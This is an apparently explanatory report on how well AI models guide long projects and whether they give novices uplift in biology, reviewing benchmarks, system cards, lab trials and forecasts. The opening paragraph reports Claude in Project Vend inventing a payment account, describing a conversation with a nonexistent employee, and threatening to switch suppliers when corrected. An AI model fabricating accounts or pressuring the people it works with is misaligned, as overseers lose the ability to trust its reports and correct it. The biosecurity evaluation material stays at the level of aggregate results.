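Claude managed the separate jobs reasonably well, from supplier research to stock management. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the first phase made no profit because of compounding mistakes and exploitable discounts. For example, Anthropic's June 2025 report says that Claude told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and that it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Claude also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out,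 it threatened to find another restocking service.

The second phase went better, but Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the results which change helped. This matters for studying sustained guidance because a better record-keeping tool and a better model would have quite different implications. Mistakes in the shop were also easy to recover from, since a bad discount cost a few dollars and Claude could try a different price the next morning.

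### What carries over to a physical project

A computer can check much of the work in programming and mathematics. A software agent whose tests take five minutes could run them 96 times in eight hours and restore the last working version after a failure. The greenhouse beginner has no program that can test her pump in April and guarantee that it will still work in May. She has to leave it on overnight, which gives her one result in the same eight hours, and if the pump fails she may lose half the seedlings.

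Physical feedback is also incomplete. A software agent can usually read the error message and every line of the code, but the model advising on the greenhouse receives only what the beginner photographs, measures or thinks to mention. Anyone standing beside the bed could see the corroded sensor, but the beginner had not shown it to the model, which named the control program as the likely cause. Written troubleshooting tests, including those in biology, can remove this difficulty by supplying the relevant facts.

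Several digital skills should still transfer. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another problem, and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Diagnosing the flood takes much the same reasoning. Finding a substitute for an out-of-stock controller resembles the supplier work in Vending-Bench, and writing the control program is ordinary coding. The project is more likely to fail because the beginner misunderstands the advice, buys the wrong part or seals the joint badly.

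When each trial is slow and expensive, choosing the next one well matters more than running many. Developers may find it hard to train models to choose well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm.

A model that suggests fewer unnecessary experiments could save a hobbyist weeks, but it relies on her to run them and report the results correctly. If a beginner wires a test incorrectly and reports that a new sensor failed, the model would draw a reasonable conclusion from a false result.

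### How a project survives from one session to the next

A project that lasts longer than one session needs a record of earlier work. The simplest record is the conversation itself, which the user can reopen until it grows too long for the context window. After that, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Some agents write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. Chatbots with memory features can store facts about the user or search earlier conversations for relevant passages, then give this material to the model with the new question. The model itself does not have to change in any of these cases, because it reads the record as part of its input.

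Vending-Bench 2 shows how heavily an agent may depend on its notes. An agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a run, but its context window, the text it can see at one time, holds only about 69,000, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the total. The software automatically trims the rest, and the agent can use notes and reminders to keep the information it will need.

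It is hard to decide in advance which details will matter. If the greenhouse assistant had recorded "moisture sensor installed" in April, that note would have been useless in late May, because the clue was that the beginner had bought the cheapest sensor, with exposed metal. A fuller note would have pointed to the fault at once. Notes can also preserve mistakes. If the assistant had written after the flood that the control program was faulty, it might have started later sessions from that belief and never questioned it.

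A longer context window only partly solves this. The early Vending-Bench failures were not linked to the window filling up, and a model can act on the wrong delivery date even when the right one is in its context. On a long project, a model also needs to recognise when an old entry is relevant to a new problem, and to correct its records when the evidence changes.

### Who supplies the continuity

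An agent working alone has to keep track of the whole project itself, because nobody corrects it if it forgets an order or drifts from its goal. Tests such as Vending-Bench are designed to expose these failures, and their results are most relevant to projects in which AI does the buying, planning and machine control with little supervision.

Most people using a model for long-horizon project scaffolding would supply much of the continuity themselves. The greenhouse beginner knows what she is building and why. Even if the model has no record of earlier sessions, she still has the half-finished frame in her garden, and she can begin a new session with a photograph and a sentence about what went wrong. A model with a fairly short time horizon could help her for months, one question at a time. Poor results from agents working alone therefore don't rule out useful guidance to a person.

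Good test results don't guarantee that a model can keep a beginner's project on track. A person can easily notice when an assistant starts discussing the wrong project, but a beginner would have trouble spotting a wrong diagnosis or knowing which details from a month earlier to include in a question. An expert could supply those details and would need less help from the model's memory. This suggests that memory features matter most for novices, who know the project's purpose but not its technical history.

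Researchers could test that by giving two groups of beginners the same model for a harmless project lasting several weeks, but giving only one group memory across sessions. If both groups finished at the same rate, the people would be keeping the project on track themselves. If the group with memory did much better, a rising time horizon would be a poor guide to the change in risk, because a developer could give beginners more help by adding memory, without releasing a more capable model.

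## How well do models plan, procure and troubleshoot in tests?

Most evidence on sustained guidance comes from tests of individual project stages, because developers can repeat them cheaply for every new model. Troubleshooting has several benchmarks with expert baselines, planning has some newer benchmarks and a few small trials, and procurement has almost no tests.

### Planning the next step

The first setback in a long project usually forces a change of plan, so someone has to keep deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this ability with 20 tasks drawn from the records of real drug discovery and genomics work. In each task, an AI agent receives what the laboratory had on file when it faced a decision and must commit to a next step. Its answer is graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

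GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Astra typically took 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. Three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. The greenhouse assistant made a similar mistake when it started with the control program, although it could explain corroded sensors once it saw the photograph.

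These scores may understate what the agents can do. An agent loses marks for departing from the laboratory's decision even if its idea would have worked just as well. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that was trivially easy for an AI solver, so the tasks are probably harder than the decisions a laboratory makes in an ordinary week.

OpenAI is exploring a related skill, predicting experimental results, with an evaluation called Bio-Probe, according to the GPT-6.2 system card as quoted by Turner. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, so the answers should not be in the model's training data. But 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability.

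### Trials of written plans

Developers also run uplift trials in which people write a plan for a harmful biological project and specialists grade it, but nobody carries it out. OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

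In 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The same paper criticises earlier uplift studies for very small samples, some with 8 to 10 participants.

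More recent results concern Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, describes a virology trial in which graders counted the critical failures in each participant's work. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In another trial, about a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

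Anthropic's trials for Mythos Preview involved 33 PhD-level biologists, who earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone. That is a large gain for trained people. But small differences should not be given much weight, because in the results for two older models, people using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using its predecessor.

The average number of failures is also an awkward guide to danger. If a single critical failure is enough to stop a project, a plan that improves from seven failures to four still doesn't work. It matters more how often a plan has none. Suppose, for illustration, that failures fall on plans at random, following a Poisson distribution. The chance of a plan with no critical failures is then

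e^(−6.6) ≈ 0.14% at an average of 6.6 failures, and e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4% at an average of 4.3.

The chance of a workable plan rises tenfold, but a small trial would probably record no successes in either case. Even if all 33 biologists had used the model and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the 95% confidence level. These calculations treat participants as equally likely to succeed, when some people are much better planners than others. A trial that produces no complete plans is therefore reassuring about the typical participant but is weak evidence about the best one in a hundred.

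### Procurement

No major AI developer appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps people with procurement alone. In the planning trials, "acquisition" means obtaining a weapon, which involves much more than buying things. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge covers every stage the company distinguishes in creating a biological threat, but OpenAI reports only one combined score.

Written questions are a poor test of procurement because stock, prices and delivery times change from week to week, and a substitute part may look fine until someone connects it. Vending-Bench includes suppliers who deliver late or bargain dishonestly, but its agents order snacks, so it doesn't test whether parts are compatible. A better harmless test would give beginners a budget for a greenhouse and a parts list with several discontinued items, and check whether the parts they bought worked together.

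The lack of evidence is a problem because people already use AI at this stage. One of the conventional weapons cases Anthropic has published concerned sourcing dual-use goods.

### Troubleshooting

Of the troubleshooting tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the benchmarks run by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has the longest published record. Each question describes a problem in laboratory work on viruses, followed by a list of statements. The model earns the mark only if it picks every correct statement and no others. Experts set the human baseline by answering questions they had not seen before, and scored about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

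In 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Scores have since risen, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's pre-release tests, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and close to Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that makes it harder to find the answers through shortcuts such as clues in the wording, so those shortcuts probably explain little of its score.

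ProtocolQA tests whether models can troubleshoot published laboratory procedures. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, but OpenAI uses an open-ended version in which the model writes its own answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test, and OpenAI uses their 80th percentile score, 54%, as its threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

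OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids well-known procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing at least several steps of any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they invented three realistic mistakes and described the resulting problems, which gave 156 questions. Another 12 experts set the baseline.

The company built its tacit-knowledge test of 60 multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions have answers that people normally learn only from others in the field. The troubleshooting questions have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

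| Test | Answer format | Human baseline | Model | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select every correct statement | About 22%, experts | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61%, refused questions left out | Not reported |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answer | 54%, 80th percentile of 19 experts | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answer | 36.4%, 80th percentile of 12 experts | GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 63.5% |
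| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test | Choose one of four answers | 80%, most common expert answer | GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Refusals make a large difference to the tacit-knowledge score. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63%). It refused another 16 or answered them only in part for safety reasons. OpenAI's adjusted score counts those 16 as correct, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model falls below OpenAI's 80% threshold only if refusals count as failures. The adjusted figures better reflect what the model knows, while the raw figure is closer to what a user would receive.

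"Expert" also means different things in different tests. SecureBio compares models with a typical expert, while OpenAI's thresholds for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench require a model to match someone near the top of the group. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI uses the experts' most common answer, and a group's combined answer is usually better than most of its members' individual answers.

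GPT-6 Astra failed to reach the expert threshold on published procedures but passed it on unpublished ones, which ought to be harder. This happened because the thresholds, set by different groups of experts, differed by almost 18 points, while the model's two scores were only seven points apart. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile used as the threshold is roughly the third-best score, so recruiting two other scientists could have changed it noticeably.

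### Novices with several models

A high score for a model working alone does not show what a novice can do with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, measured this on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The 57 participants, all novices in biology, worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

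Ten participants with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and most completed a single coding task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for a long virology design exercise.

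Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. The simpler uplift ratio, U, is about 3.4. The gain is large by either measure, although the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

| Task set | Time limit | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
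| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The exception was a test of molecular biology techniques, on which the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had an hour and a half, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices.

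The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, almost twice the score of novices using AI. About five in six participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't judge an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one, though checking is usually sensible. Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

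Of the eight task sets, Long-Form Virology is the closest to a long project and the only one that showed no uplift. Participants received the published paper that the exercise was based on. The researchers suspect that this removed much of the benefit of AI, which would suggest that the models helped in the other task sets partly by finding the right source. The evidence is weak because the exercise was a single task with about 15 participants, and their instructions accidentally left out a required part of the answer.

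The 13 hours were divided into shorter periods. Participants had two hours to study the paper, one hour for the first part and up to two hours for each of the other five.

### What the half-hourly guesses add

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. These repeated guesses show when the AI helps, when more time with it stops helping, and whether it ever leads people away from a correct answer. A final score alone would not show whether a participant reached the right answer after half an hour or only at the end, or had it and then abandoned it.

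On most task sets, scores rose over time for people with AI and stayed largely flat for people with only the internet. A test that stopped after the first answer would therefore have missed part of the uplift. On Long-Form Virology, however, the scores of people with AI declined slightly as they continued.

The confidence ratings are more worrying for the person relying on the advice, because people who felt certain were wrong more often than right, even with AI. Participants who said they were 100% sure averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and about 35% without it. A confident mistake in a test only lowers a score, but the greenhouse beginner would act on it and might not discover it until the beds flooded.

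The participants' notes give some support to the idea that recovering from mistakes matters more than first instructions. Notes from participants with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to show them correcting a major error, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 67 points and an AI system classified the notes. Only 12% of participants considered error detection the most useful help they received, and they more often named explaining concepts or finding information. People may therefore be poor judges of which help makes a difference, so a survey of users could miss it.

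### From test scores to finished projects

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Part of this gap comes from the question format. Troubleshooting questions supply the relevant details, which the greenhouse beginner had to find for herself, and the VCT also includes the right explanation in its list of possible answers. LabBench leaves out such pointers, and its one-sentence hints show how much a pointer can help.

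Some newer tests use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on images from scientific papers may leave out. Using raw data makes the test more like the problems people face at the bench, though someone still has to choose the data and give them to the agent.

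Format also affects what a percentage means. Someone who guesses on a four-option question will be right 25% of the time. For a VCT-style question with n statements, each either true or false, random guessing succeeds with probability

(1/2)^n,

which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. A score of 61% on the VCT is therefore far more impressive than 61% on the tacit-knowledge test. The 5.1% that novices scored without AI is slightly below what guessing would earn on questions with four statements.

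Easy test formats are still useful for ruling out risk. If a model can't identify a corroded sensor when a question describes the corrosion and lists the sensor among the answers, it is unlikely to help a beginner who sends a blurred photograph. But a model that answers correctly may still be unable to help that beginner, so once the leading models pass such a test, the results no longer offer reassurance and show little about how dangerous the models are.

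OpenAI believes that its tacit-knowledge test could be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes capable models from one another, and that TroubleshootingBench may be close. It is considering retiring both. GPT-6 Astra answers fewer than half of the TroubleshootingBench questions correctly, but this is already well above the test's threshold, so a higher score would not change the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) still includes TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA among its biology tests, but not the tacit-knowledge test.

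GPT-6 Astra stays below the 54% threshold on ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts as correct, but it exceeds the expert baselines on the VCT and TroubleshootingBench. Because these tests measure roughly the same ability, the low ProtocolQA score can't rule out the risk by itself. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology despite that result.

Even high scores on every stage would not show how often a whole project would be completed, because each question in these tests starts afresh and earlier mistakes don't carry over. The planning trials come closer because graders judge a whole plan. In those trials, AI raised marks substantially but produced no complete protocols. The contrast between scores and completed work is sharper when people work by hand. The novices working at computers more than tripled their accuracy with models from 2025, but in Active Site's laboratory trial, models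 from the same year made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of tasks.

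## What happens when novices attempt the whole job with AI help?

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest published test of novices doing laboratory work with AI help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that people with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. But only nine of the 153 completed it, so the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

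### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most of the participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other scientific or technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though many knew some biology.

All participants first took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them a procedure or showed them how to use the equipment. For each task, they received a goal and a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

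The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers. The internet-only group could search, watch videos and read forums. Neither group could post questions or message anyone for help.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the work began, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the kind of models being tested, was one of the funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

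The trial had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, and the last was a measurement task. The middle three, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, represent the main laboratory skills involved in making a virus. The trial used a harmless virus.

Even the core sequence didn't cover a whole project. Participants didn't buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks as separate exercises. The greenhouse equivalent would be giving a beginner a workshop stocked with every part and some decoys, and asking for a frame, a watering system and a roof vent that never have to work together.

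### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site also published the results for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
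| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The uplift ratio for the core sequence is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, gave the clearest sign of a benefit. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This comparison leaves out people who quit or missed sessions, which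 weakens the protection random assignment gives against differences between the groups. However, 64 people remained in each group, so uneven dropout is an unlikely explanation.

The results also bear on the ten-stage example, which assumed that success at one stage has no bearing on the next. Multiplying the internet-only group's rates for the three core tasks gives

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.2%,

or about one person in 76. Five finished. One reason is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, but even after allowing for that rule, independence predicts fewer than two finishers. The same few people evidently tended to succeed at more than one task. An evaluator who had multiplied separate stage scores would have underestimated this group's completion rate by a factor of five.

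### How many people would settle it?

The trial's designers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Because so few finished, the trial had much less power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

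A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0660² ≈ 317.

A slightly more exact calculation gives 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a 1.42-fold improvement from the same starting point, would take about 1,500 people per group.

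A study could instead measure an outcome that more people achieve. With about 200 people per group, it could detect a rise like the one in cell culture, from 55.3% to 68.8%, even though that is only a 1.25-fold increase. But cell culture is only one part of the work, and many people who managed it got no further. Giving participants more time might help more, because it could raise the number who finish without changing what counts as finishing.

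### Progress that the main result misses

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the model, there is a 95% chance that the true value is in that range. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%.

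This is the trial's most informative single estimate, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also uses tasks with many successes, such as cell culture, to inform the estimate for tasks with few, which is reasonable only if AI helps with them in roughly similar ways. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to one typical task. A gain of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.9 for the set. The model's direct estimate for the core sequence is much lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

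Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group reached each step except the last one in DNA assembly. The statistical model's probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group's lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the first five, so an early lead carries over to the later ones.

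Still, partial progress matters more in a long project than in an eight-week trial. A participant who is two steps from finishing when the trial ends counts as a failure, but someone working at home could keep going. Whether more time would help depends on why the person was stuck. It would help someone whose cells keep dying through clumsiness much more than someone following a plan that can't work.

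### What people did with the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, the step that solved the greenhouse flood. Neither heavier use of the models nor more uploads predicted success in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

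Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

In the DNA assembly task, the AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. The models often got the details wrong, even though much of the task is done at a computer before any lab work and so ought to suit a language model.

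### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the poor completion rates was that beginners lacked tacit knowledge that no written advice could replace. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this by reviewing the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) followed all 77 people through the DNA assembly task.

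| Point reached | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Started in the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Chose the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also chose the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do and failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 44 had the wrong materials or the wrong method, so they would have failed regardless of their hands-on skill. That leaves only 17 failures that a lack of hands-on skill might explain.

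Counting only the 29 people who chose correctly, the success rate at the hands-on step rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure is best read as an upper limit for beginners in general, because those 29 were not a random sample and may have been more careful, asked better questions or known more biology than the others. If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. If none of the others could have managed the hands-on work, the number would have stayed at 12.

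The failures aren't all the models' fault either. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this decision partly because they expected a model to get it right given enough context, but a novice may not know what context to provide. A failure can therefore come from a vague question as well as from a wrong answer. The table also covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how often people without AI made the same mistakes. Those people completed the task slightly more often, which suggests that the models gave little or no net advantage on it.

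The reanalysis also gives a real example of the limits of retrying. Participants had eight weeks and could try as many times as they wanted, but 27 of them still had the wrong materials in their last attempt.

Most importantly for the present, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the 2025 models made, and that they cope much better with badly written prompts. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners write bad prompts. A model that can work out what "it flooded again" refers to, or request a photograph, needs less skill from the user.

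This makes a larger effect likely in a repeat of the trial, but it doesn't show how large, because better answers to old questions don't necessarily lead to more finished work. In the most favourable case, all 60 people would receive and follow correct advice and 41% of them would succeed. The completion rate for DNA assembly would then double, from 16% to 32% of the AI group. But only 14 people in that group succeeded at virus production, so no more than 18% could have completed the core sequence unless the newer models also helped with that task.

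### Smaller trials and unpublished ones

Before Active Site's trial, hands-on studies were rare, and most were brief or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one such study, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

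On the first attempt, one person without AI and three people with it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a final gap at least that large in favor of the AI group half the time. Experts also briefly guided participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap and makes the result poor evidence of what people could do without expert help.

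The pilot is more useful for the researchers' observations than for its completion rate, which can't explain why a volunteer failed. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers conclude that future studies should prioritize detailed description over statistical significance.

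That advice suits small studies but is less convincing as a general rule, because a developer deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold needs to know how often people succeed as well as how they fail. One study can supply both. Active Site's trial measured completion rates, and the explanation for many of the failures came from the notebooks a year later.

The task was also too easy in one study and too hard in the other. At Los Alamos, most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for improvement. In Cambridge, hardly anyone finished in either group. Researchers need a task that people rarely complete without AI but could complete with good advice, and they have to guess in advance which tasks those are.

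The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more positive about AI help in the lab. In the institute's internal studies, novices with an AI model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. But the report doesn't give the number of participants, the success rates or any results for a comparison group. Its statement that novices can succeed with AI is compatible with Active Site's results, since some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with and without AI.

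The finding about heavier use conflicts with Active Site's finding that it made no measurable difference. The tasks, models or training may have differed. Heavier use may also reflect determination, or getting far enough to have more questions. To find out whether interaction itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the model more or less.

The institute gives firmer numbers for written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure as people with only the internet. This fits the computer-based novice trials, where the gains were also much larger than any seen in laboratory work.

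No physical trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on Active Site's 2025 results for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra's multi-week project in November was a simulation with no human participants.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

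Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the true rates, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. But the virologists' forecasts imply a smaller proportional gain from AI, a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The virologists' main error was overestimating what beginners can do in eight weeks, with or without AI. The samples were small, so the ranking of the groups is only suggestive.

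The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people finished with AI and only 5% without it. They evidently consider such trials relevant to the danger, though a fivefold higher completion rate only roughly doubled their original estimate.

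They predicted a success rate with AI of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts now look low. They assumed that the barriers of 2025 would fall slowly, but the reanalysis suggests that one barrier was bad advice of a kind that newer models have largely stopped giving. Parry and colleagues themselves note that AI benchmark scores have been outpacing most forecasters' expectations.

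### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics of the trial think it studied the wrong people. They argue that experts should benefit from a new model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. On this view, novice uplift is a late warning, since people with partial training may have had the same help for a year or more by the time a trial detects a large gain among novices.

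The critics have some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior US army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But Aum's attempts at biological weapons failed despite its members' education and money, so its case can support either side. Trained people do attempt such weapons, and because their training alone may not be enough, help with one specific obstacle could be dangerous.

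The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, there would be 300 such people in a country of 300 million, but on average only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. For the experts to pose as large a threat, each would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

Even a ratio that large could easily hold if a novice's chance of success is close to zero. The argument from numbers becomes strong only once AI has raised that chance well above zero, which is what novice trials are meant to detect. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more willing than anyone else to do harm. It further assumes that their attacks would be no worse than those of novices, which is doubtful.

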